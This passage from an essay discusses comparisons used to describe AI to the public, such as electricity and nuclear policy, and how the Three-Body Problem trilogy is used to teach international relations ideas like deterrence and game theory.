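They suggest describing AI with several less alarming comparisons, such as electricity, the steam engine and the internet, because none fits completely. This could calm the public, but it could also hide real dangers. Comparing AI to electricity, for example, leaves out the danger that a rival's AI might get into a government's computers.

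A comparison can be useful even where it fails. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that if a successful nuclear policy does not suit AI, it is worth learning why. Readers could likewise ask why Luo Ji exempts Earth from the dark forest and which of his reasons still hold.

Some teachers are already using the trilogy to compare theories. *The Three-Body Problem and International Relations* (University Press of Florida, 2026), edited by James Wesley Hutto and Wendy Whitman Cobb, uses scenes from the novels to teach ideas such as deterrence, negotiation and game theory. Both editors teach strategy at the US Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies. One chapter is called "Mearsheimer's Universe Is a Dark Forest", after the neorealist John Mearsheimer. Others cover diplomacy, the limits of realism, and the trilogy as utopian thought. Students who use the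 whole book will see the fatalist interpretation alongside alternatives, which readers of a newspaper column or a popular Zhihu answer usually don't.
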